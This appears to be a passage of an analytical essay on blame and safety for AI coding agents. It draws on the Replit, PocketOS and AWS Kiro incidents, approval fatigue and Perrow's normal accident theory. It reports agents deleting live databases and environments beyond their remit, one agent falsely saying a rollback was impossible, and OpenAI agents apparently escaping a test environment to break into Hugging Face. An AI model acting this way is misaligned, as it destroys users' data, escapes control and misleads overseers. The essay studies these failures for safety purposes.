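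Agents have been wrong about their own failures before. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent made by Replit, another coding company, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes, then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. At PocketOS, the session log could show whether the agent had assumed before the deletion that it would affect only the testing environment. The agent's confession can't establish that. Even if the confession is entirely true, it covers only the agent's part, not who gave the token such broad permissions or why the API had no undo.

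### The Kiro agent and the AWS interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses and sells a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers did not need the second approval that such changes normally require.

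Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) adds that, according to Amazon, the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected" and Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

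The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two sides disagree less about the December event than the tone of the rebuttal suggests. Both say the engineer had unusually wide permissions, and Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. They disagree about which of these was the cause.

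Amazon is right that a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to a user) would be dangerous whoever used it. But the role only made it possible to delete the live environment. Someone or something still had to decide that deleting it was a good way to fix it, and an experienced engineer might have been slower to decide that. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement doesn't include the comparison needed to support that answer, between similar changes made with and without the tools.

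After the interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to its live production systems. The Decoder wrote that this "sits uneasily" with the claim of simple user error. That inference seems hasty, because requiring a second person's review is also a sensible response to an ordinary human mistake. American federal courts generally do not accept a later safeguard as proof of earlier negligence, partly because that would discourage companies from adding safeguards.

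The new rule implies that one engineer's access had been enough to expose a live system, and that AWS would no longer accept this. "User error" is therefore an incomplete explanation, even if Kiro played no special part. But peer review might not have prevented the deletion. A colleague may approve an engineer's access without knowing what an agent will later do with it, which would be another partial approval.

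### Applying the three tests of fault

No public account identifies a rule that anyone at PocketOS or Railway broke. This means little at a small company, which may have had few rules about tokens or backups.

It is more doubtful that everyone acted reasonably. Crane knew that his customers could not operate without his data. Keeping a recent copy with another provider would have cost little compared with losing three months of bookings, even if that loss looked unlikely. Crane has some excuse, because Railway called its copies "backups", which suggests that they will survive the loss of the original. Leaving the token in an ordinary file was also poor practice, though less reckless if Crane believed that the token could only be used to change web addresses.

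Railway also skipped an easy precaution. It already thought accidental deletion likely enough to give dashboard users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and it extended the same protection to the API within days of the incident. The company also knew that agents used its platform. According to Crane, it had promoted a new connection for agents the day before the deletion, which makes it harder for Railway to say that it expected only scripts. The agent at PocketOS didn't use that connection, which Abdelwahab says has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so Crane's criticism of the connection has little to do with the cause.

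Like the manufacturer's three approvals in the invoice case, neither party's decisions were enough on their own to cause the harm. If the dashboard's grace period had applied, the damage done with the stored token could have been undone. If Crane had kept the token out of the agent's reach, the lack of an undo would not have mattered that day. But PocketOS is not a clear example of a failure in which no single person erred, because at least two parties probably acted unreasonably.

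The AWS case is harder to judge because "user error" could refer to more than one person. One may have set up the role and another may have used it. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, and that the engineer's broader permissions changed this. The engineer broke a rule if they knowingly bypassed the requirement, but may have followed every instruction they had if they were never prompted for a second approval.

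A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". This bears on whether people acted reasonably, but almost any outage looks foreseeable afterwards. A warning in November would have been much stronger evidence. On the last test, the misconfigured role deleted nothing by itself, and with ordinary permissions Kiro would reportedly have needed approval from two people. AWS's internal review presumably records who set the role and what the engineer saw, but neither is clear from the public statements.

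### What a human approval can add

An approval is useful if the approver knows something the agent does not and has the time and authority to act on it. Anyone at PocketOS could have said that rental firms depended on the live database. An approval also makes the agent wait, which matters when one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

But people asked to approve an action don't always apply what they know. The agent's command identified the volume only by a long string of letters and digits. If Cursor had shown Crane that command and asked for permission, he could easily have said yes, because he believed the agent was working in the testing environment. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Typing the name would at least make the person look at what they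 were about to delete.

Frequent requests make people less careful, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. They therefore get little practice at refusing, though the figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. If an engineer sees 100 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, a harmful request arrives about once every ten working days, and an engineer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time.

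A related problem is automation complacency, where people pay less attention to a system because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of experiments and found it in experts as well as beginners, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention. They also found that simple practice did not cure it. A supervisor may therefore pay less attention to an agent that makes fewer mistakes, which would undo some of the safety gained from the better agent.

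Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and watch the agent more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the same coding agent let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have found it a better use of their attention to step in when something looks wrong than to approve every step. This works when a mistake unfolds slowly or can be reversed, but it would not have helped with a deletion that took nine seconds and could not be undone.

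Even attentive approvers often lack context. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, though they had only a dozen requests to consider. An engineer at work sees many more requests and far fewer dangerous ones, so the rate in practice could well be higher.

A failure at Amazon's retail business in March 2026 shows the same weakness. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's website had four high-severity incidents in a week. Amazon says that none involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer stood between the AI and the live system but passed the mistake on, probably because checking the advice would have required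 knowing that the wiki was out of date.

Accounts differ on what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. If the requirement does exist, its value depends on whether the senior engineers check the source of the advice or only read the resulting change.

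Human review also takes a lot of work. Information Age cites a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, a security company, in which roughly 86% said that agents required more work to oversee than they saved. Rubrik sells products to these leaders, but the result helps explain why companies are tempted to turn off the approval prompts.

### Why extra reviewers add less than expected

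If one reviewer misses problems, a company can add two more. If each reviewer misses 10% of problems and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of problems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

However, reviewers often miss a problem for the same reason. All three may read the same misleading summary or rely on the same outdated wiki. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure: several safeguards fail for one reason, so they protect less than independent safeguards would. If each reviewer misses 10% of problems, and a tenth of those misses share a cause, then 1% of problems get past all three for that reason. Each reviewer independently misses another 9%, so all three miss the same problem by chance 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.07% of the time. The total is about 1.07%, or 107 problems in 10,000.

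| Reviewers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding reviewers can never bring the right-hand column below 1%. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would help far more than adding a fourth reviewer, cutting the figure for three people from 1.07% to about 0.59%. In practice, this means giving reviewers different information. For example, one could read the proposed change while another checks what the agent's token can access.

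These figures also assume that reviewers are equally careful however many of them there are. People who know that two colleagues will check the same request may well check it less carefully. If each of the three then misses 20% of problems, with the same tenth sharing a cause, about 2.58% get past all of them, compared with 1.81% for two careful reviewers. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, raises a related doubt in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), pointing out that mandatory peer review needs experienced engineers and that Amazon has been laying people off by the thousands.

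The one-tenth share is only an illustration, and for AI reviewers the true share could be much larger. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. These results are a reason to doubt that a second model provides an independent check, although the 60% figure does not measure the same thing as the shared misses in the table.

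PocketOS had two common-cause failures. The deletion removed both the data and the backups because they were in the same place. Crane also complains that Cursor's built-in safety instructions and his own project rules "failed simultaneously". Both were text that the same model had to read and follow, so whatever led it to disregard one could easily lead it to disregard the other. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion however the model behaved.

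### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure can similarly fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

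Amazon's explanation of the Kiro interruption fits this pattern well because it blames a user and clears the product. Quinn, who doesn't use Elish's term, accuses the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect an AI tool. He notes that AWS usually responds to an outage with a short notice or a technical summary, but that once AI was involved, Amazon published two posts "correcting" the Financial Times within three weeks. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. An engineer under that pressure was not entirely free in choosing the tool.

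Quinn is a professional critic of AWS and says he has not used Kiro at scale. Amazon also named no individual in its statement, and a company can speak of "user error" in public while running a blameless review (one that does not look for someone to punish) in private. There is no public record of what happened to the engineer's reputation inside AWS.

The opposing view is that operators sometimes choose the risky setting. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, compares running agents near live systems to driving a race car at 200 miles an hour, where nobody gets the speed without the danger. He thinks Crane should have kept the agent isolated from the live database and got what he deserved. Gruber has a point, because someone who chooses a risky setting knowing the danger is not a crumple zone. Kiro asks for permission unless a user configures it otherwise, and experienced users of Anthropic's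 coding agent turn such prompts off in a large share of sessions.

But Crane says the agent was doing a routine job in a testing environment and that he had no idea the token could delete live data. He later told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Gruber himself adds that many people who let agents run freely "have no idea whatsoever what they're actually doing". That may make them negligent, but it is hard to say they accepted a risk they didn't know about.

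The people involved also assigned blame in ways that suited them. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token, though he also acknowledged that the API had lacked a delay. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and said little about his own part. He can fairly be held responsible for the token file and the lack of a recent copy elsewhere, because he controlled both. He had no control over Railway's decision to allow 48 hours to undo a deletion made by a person but no time to undo one made by a program.

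## The normal accident account and how well it fits AI agents

Operators took much of the blame for the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident, concluded instead that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), he developed this view into a general theory of technologies that fail even when the people running them do nothing badly wrong. Researchers have since applied the theory to AI, and in August 2026 an essay used it to explain an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

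### Why Perrow calls some accidents normal

Perrow starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail sometimes, so engineers add backups and alarms. These can usually handle one failure at a time. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer considered and get past the safeguards.

How easily this happens depends on what Perrow calls interactive complexity. In a linear system, parts affect one another in an expected order, as when a stoppage on an assembly line holds up the next station. In a complex system, they also affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that people have forgotten, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. One of Perrow's examples is the oil tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a badly charted wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened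 to be where a cargo tank met the pump room, and it opened a path that nobody had designed between the cargo and the engines. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Building fighter planes is difficult but mostly linear, while a university is complex. Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear.

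How tightly a system is coupled determines whether people can recover once failures have combined. In a tightly coupled system, processes can't wait, steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies and staff have little slack. Any buffer or substitute has to be part of the design, whereas people can often improvise one in a loosely coupled system.

A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that its operators can neither understand in time nor stop. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare. He compares them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

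An accident that will happen "eventually" may take a very long time to happen. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 0.4% over a 40-year life. For 100 independent plants running for 40 years each, it is about 33%. The theory therefore matters more to a whole industry than to the manager of a single plant.

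Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* includes a chart that sorts systems into four cells by complexity and coupling. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled, which makes them the most exposed to normal accidents. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, so people may be unable to stop a failure, but they understand what is happening. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, because a department can replace an absent teacher or postpone a decision. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled.

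The dangerous cell also poses a dilemma for management. Tight coupling favours central control, since responses must be immediate and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But complexity favours giving authority to the people nearest the equipment, who can best make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both.

### Three Mile Island

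The accident probably began when a faulty valve let water into the equipment that purified the plant's feedwater. This interrupted the flow of cold water that carried heat away from the reactor. A backup supply should have taken over, but somebody had left two of its valves closed after a routine test, and a hanging tag hid the indicator light that would have shown they were closed.

A relief valve opened to release rising pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The control panel showed the valve as closed. The plant had installed that indicator after an earlier failure of the valve, but, as Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

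Emergency pumps came on to replace the lost water, and the operators then saw contradictory readings. Pressure was low in the reactor but high and rising in the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates reactor pressure. No gauge directly measured the water level in the core. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill up completely, so they cut the emergency pumps back to about half. But steam in the core had made the readings misleading, and the reduced flow left the fuel with too little water. More than half of the core melted. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, which may have saved the rest.

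According to Perrow, four failures combined, and the operators would have handled any one of them alone easily. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in the new safety device. So many alarms went off that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout of events was an hour and a half behind.

By the tests of fault used so far, the operators did little wrong. They followed their training and drew a reasonable conclusion from the readings. The company was more at fault, because it had left three backup pumps out of service for two weeks, in breach of federal regulations. Perrow writes that people there did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he argues that trying harder would only have postponed one.

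### What the two properties look like in an agent deployment

Several signs of complexity are visible before anything goes wrong. One is a credential that several agents share, or that reaches systems unrelated to the task. It connects parts of the company that nobody meant to connect, much as the gash connected the tanker's cargo to its engine room. Another is a service that many agents depend on, such as a common memory store or a single underlying model, because one fault can affect them all at once. A third is that supervisors rely on the agent's own summary of what it did, which puts them in the position of the operators who trusted the indicator light.

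*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce by examining its components separately. This is close to Perrow's idea, but the interaction does not have to be unpredictable. In the invoice case, anyone who had seen all the rules could have predicted the twelve payments by hand.

Speed and reversibility indicate how tightly an agent is coupled to whatever it acts on. The coupling is tight if the agent acts faster than anyone can read its actions, especially if it can delete, pay or publish irreversibly. A restorable copy or a holding period loosens the coupling. At PocketOS, the same deletion was loosely coupled through the dashboard, which had a grace period, but tightly coupled through the API.

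A delay helps only if someone uses it to catch errors. The manufacturer's invoices sat in the queue long enough for someone to cancel the duplicates, but no one was checking it. That loss was avoidable in a way that Perrow's accidents are not.

None of these signs is a property of the language model. The same model could therefore be in any of the four cells, depending on what a company connects it to:

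| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | It drafts replies to customers from one read-only database, and a clerk sends them later in the day | It pays approved invoices from one account, instantly and with no way to recall the money |
| **Complex** | It edits a shared copy of the company's software with a dozen other agents, and nobody releases the result until Friday | It repairs live servers alongside other agents, all using one administrator's credential, and deletions are immediate |

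A company can move a deployment from one cell of Perrow's grid to another in an afternoon by issuing a new credential or removing a delay, much faster than engineers could rearrange a nuclear reactor. A classification made at launch may therefore soon be out of date.

### Whether the theory is precise enough, and how much it covers

Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), objects that Perrow defines his concepts so loosely that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. Assembly lines, for example, are loosely coupled on Perrow's chart, but John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), which is largely sympathetic to the theory, calls them tightly coupled because one failure halts the whole line.

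There is also a danger of circularity. In a footnote, Perrow concedes that he may have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they had accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote this footnote and add that the chart predicts badly. Nobody has ever accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon, and airliners rarely crash, although both are in the dangerous cell. Many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates, yet they are a kind of manufacturing, which Perrow generally rates as low-risk. (He does put chemical plants in the dangerous cell, so this last example is less damaging than it sounds.)

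Perrow can reply that normal accidents are rare by definition, but this makes the theory hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a long record without a normal accident does not rule one out. Downer defends the concept as an ideal type, which can be useful even if people disagree about borderline cases. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a particular deployment is dangerous.

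Leveson and colleagues propose a more practical remedy, classifying systems by their actual design instead of by industry. Perrow puts spacecraft in his dangerous cell, but their engineers design them conservatively, with loose coupling. The remedy suits agents well because an auditor can check whether a credential is shared or a deletion is reversible without knowing whether the deployment has ever failed, which avoids the circularity.

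Hopkins also objects that very few accidents fit the theory, and Perrow largely agrees. In *Accidents, Normal*, he excludes the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters because people made large and avoidable mistakes. Downer does not consider this a flaw, because a theory of unavoidable accidents does not have to explain avoidable ones.

A more serious objection is that the theory may not explain its own main example, Three Mile Island. Hopkins argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain the accident. Perrow's own account contains good evidence for this. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a stuck relief valve and cut back the emergency pumps, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built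 both reactors, wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with similar equipment. The memo went from department to department for months. When a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler, the manager gave an offhand, ambiguous answer.

Perrow responds that such warnings stand out only in retrospect. Nuclear plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year. Some of the manufacturer's experts also believed, with some reason, that the memo's advice was dangerous. When the company issued the new instructions after the accident, they caused trouble at another plant, and the company revised them back towards the old ones.

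This reply works better for the operators than for the manufacturer. The operators could not have known which of thousands of reports applied to them, but the manufacturer's staff had a specific warning about a specific action and could easily have told the plants that the experts disagreed. The best explanation of Three Mile Island is probably that complexity made the accident hard to understand while it was happening and poor management made it more likely.

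### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Perrow defines accidents in terms of failures, such as a stuck valve or a misread dial. Leveson and colleagues think this confuses reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, so either property can exist without the other.

Their example is the Mars Polar Lander. Extending the spacecraft's legs during the descent produced a brief electrical signal, as engineers expected. As its specification required, the software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and switched off the engines. The lander crashed although every part had worked correctly. They find the same pattern among people in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where those responsible for the vessel's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions that were sensible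 locally but interacted badly.

This correction matters for agents because no component failed in the invoice case. It leaves most of Perrow's argument intact, since he also locates the danger in interactions, but it weakens the case for his pessimism. He doubts that safety measures can keep up, because backups add complexity, whereas Leveson and colleagues point out that backups are among the least effective safety measures. Designers can often simplify the system instead by removing a hazard or separating two parts. For example, they can remove the delete permission from an agent's credential.

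### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, which also challenges Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. They found thorough technical knowledge, constant training, a preoccupation with what might go wrong, and a willingness to let front-line staff make decisions in a crisis. On this view, an organisation can resolve Perrow's management dilemma by spreading decisions widely, provided everyone shares the same priorities.

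The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so, as Leveson and colleagues note, their evidence can't show that the practices caused the records. Leveson and colleagues also argue that the organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and aircraft carriers in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather.

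The organisations also had stable technology and decades to learn it. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from within this research tradition, acknowledges that their performance took many years to develop in every case. A company whose agents run on a new model every few months does not have that long to learn how the agents behave.

The practice of letting anyone stop an operation does transfer to AI agents, provided that stopping is safe. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may abort a landing because an aborted landing is almost always safe there. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. Any employee should be able to halt an agent that is drafting documents. But halting an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave the records split between two systems, so somebody has to design a safe stopping point beforehand.

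### Accidents that come from a mistaken belief

Downer agrees with Perrow that some accidents are unavoidable but adds another kind, the epistemic accident, which requires neither complexity nor tight coupling. It happens because a technical belief that people had good reasons to hold turns out to be false.

In April 1988, an eighteen-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin so that any tear would stop after a short distance, and engineers believed no crack could grow too long for this protection to work between inspections. The company had tested this by pressurising and depressurising a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in service. But the test section was new, well bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flawed bonding and flew in salty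 air. Almost invisible cracks around its rivets suddenly joined into one.

A normal accident is a coincidence that will probably never recur in the same form, so engineers learn little from it beyond the general danger of complexity. An epistemic accident will recur wherever people rely on the same false belief, but engineers can learn from it what to correct. Epistemic accidents are more likely when a technology is very new, as AI agents are.

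Recurrence therefore gives a rough way to tell normal accidents from epistemic ones. Agents from two different companies deleted live databases, first in the Replit case and later at PocketOS. In the study by Jones and colleagues, many of the instructions that had caused harm with one desktop agent also caused harm with others. A widespread mistaken belief about agents, such as that they will obey a written rule against destructive commands, explains this pattern better than one-off coincidences, which would not carry over from one agent to another. However, the belief excuses people only until it is publicly known to be false. After that, a company that loses a database this way can't call it an epistemic accident.

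### From a warning about AI to a label for an incident

Matthijs Maas, in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), made an early case that AI fits Perrow's theory. He argued that AI systems are opaque, that they often act too quickly for a human supervisor to step in, that automatic safety features add parts that can fail, and that developers have goals besides safety. He thought many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. But he made an exception for decisions that people carry out slowly, such as sentencing, because the delay gives them a chance to notice mistakes.

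Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined Perrow's theory with high-reliability research. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest that the two describe different periods in an organisation's life. Good practices hold at first, then daily work slowly departs from written procedure. This does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination that people can no longer manage.

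Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of the time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten, and it has, now that agents call tools and other agents. They also added two properties: AI is incomplete, meaning that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy, and it is easily available. Availability matters because a rare disaster becomes likely to happen somewhere when many companies use the same set-up. If 10,000 companies copy a set-up with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has a disaster within a year.

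Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling. The screen would make the agent wait, but the person approving may not scrutinize the action much because of approval fatigue.

These applications often use the concept more loosely than Perrow did. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described, and Maas lists Challenger among the accidents that the theory has helped to explain, but Perrow counted neither as a normal accident. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software, applies the concept more strictly to a Patriot battery's failure in 1991 to intercept a missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the study concludes that this was not a normal accident because specialists already knew about the timing error that caused it and had written a fix.

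The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face a normal accident. The description partly fits, because the path to the internet that Raftari traced came from a combination of controls, which is interactive complexity.

The port-scanning alert during the evaluation counts against calling the incident a normal accident, but not decisively. Perrow expects normal accidents to have warnings that make sense only afterwards, so it matters whether this alert stood out from the routine noise of a cybersecurity test. If people understood the danger and carried on, the incident was instead what Perrow calls a calculated risk.

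Coupling is a bigger problem for the label. The essay itself quotes an OpenAI executive's remark that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks". At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes. Weeks are long enough to notice a problem, argue about it and switch the agents off. Individual steps of the attack may have been very fast, but the episode as a whole looks more like a failure to use the available time than a lack of time.

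### Learning from accidents or redesigning the system

The essay and Perrow also draw opposite conclusions. Perrow thought society should abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that society may reasonably decide to live with normal accidents where redesign would cost more, and that an accident people can understand is "a gift". Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the creation of the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time staff and grew into an international network over about 15 years.

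If the OpenAI incident were a normal accident, Downer's analysis implies that we could learn little from its particular causes, because they would never line up again. The essay's optimism suits an epistemic accident better. That optimism is still defensible, because an emergency team is useful whatever the next accident looks like. But the Morris worm did little harm partly by luck. Perrow reports that after Bhopal, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly. Wind, timing and distance had spared the people nearby. A company that waits for accidents to learn from can't ensure that they will be minor.

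The essay also overstates the disagreement when it claims that Perrow never considered whether redesign was worth the cost. His harshest advice was for technologies with catastrophic potential, and elsewhere he accepted mishaps he called "irritating but tolerable".

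## How safety margins shrink through small reasonable steps

Perrow's chart shows how dangerous a system is at one moment, but many dangerous systems were once safer. Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan, Scott Snook and Sidney Dekker gave the best-known accounts of drift, the gradual move from safety towards danger. They agree that drift can happen without a reckless decision, but they differ on what drifts and why the people involved don't notice.

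### Four accounts of drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries: the point where the organisation goes bankrupt, the point where staff can't sustain the workload, and the point where accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary.

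Managers see the budget every month and staff know when they are tired, but nobody can see how close the next accident is. Extra safeguards can make it even harder to see. If a task has several checks, someone who skips one sees no effect, because the rest still work. The remaining margin depends on which checks other people have skipped, as it did in the invoice case.

Vaughan, an American sociologist, described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In the space shuttle's booster rockets, rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. The designers expected no gas to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so they accepted the damage. Later flights brought more damage, and they accepted that too. In 1985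 NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction for every later flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from their own safety standard as normal because nothing terrible has come of it.

On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters argued against launching it the next morning. NASA had once required evidence that a launch was safe, but by then people urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026). The engineers' managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

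Perrow considered Challenger too avoidable to be a normal accident, whereas Vaughan found that the managers had followed the rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Both can be right, because the organisation could have avoided the mistake in any of the five years before the launch, even if each decision to accept the risk seemed justified to the people who signed off on it.

In 1994, American fighter jets accidentally shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopters were using a different radio frequency from the fighters and an identification code meant for a different area. Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) traces such gaps to about three years in which each unit adapted general rules to its own work, a process he calls practical drift. This drift does little harm while the units work separately, but when they suddenly have to act together,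 each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. The same could happen with an agent if its developers stop reviewing the changes it makes and the security team, unaware of this, gives it a more powerful credential.

Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, brought many of these ideas together in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He lists five features of drift:

- Scarcity and competition push people to do more with less.
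- Change comes in small steps, each of which sets the precedent for the next.
- Small differences at the start can have large effects later.
- The technology behaves in ways that its designers did not fully predict.
- The regulators and safety departments that should stop the drift help to legitimise it.

One of his main examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out, killing all 88 people aboard. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. Over the years, the airline extended the interval in several steps to about 2,550 hours, and the regulator accepted this.

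An auditor who compared written rules with daily practice would find the kind of drift Snook describes, because practice has moved away from the rules. The same auditor could entirely miss the kind Vaughan describes, because at NASA the standard changed along with the practice and the paperwork was in order.

### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.1% of its runs, and each change to its tools, permissions or supervision raises that risk by 15%. After ten changes, the risk is 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05 times the original, or about 0.4%. Reviewers who compare each proposal with the current set-up see only a 15% increase each time. To see the fourfold rise, they would have to compare the proposal with the set-up the company first approved.

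| Changes so far | Harm rate per run | Chance of 300 harmless runs in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 30% |
| 15 | 0.81% | 9% |
| 20 | 1.64% | 0.7% |

Real changes are less regular than this. Some reduce risk, and if each change added 15% of the original risk instead of compounding, ten changes would multiply the risk by only 2.5. But a good record is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Even after the risk has quadrupled, the agent has a 30% chance of completing 300 runs without harm, as the last column shows.

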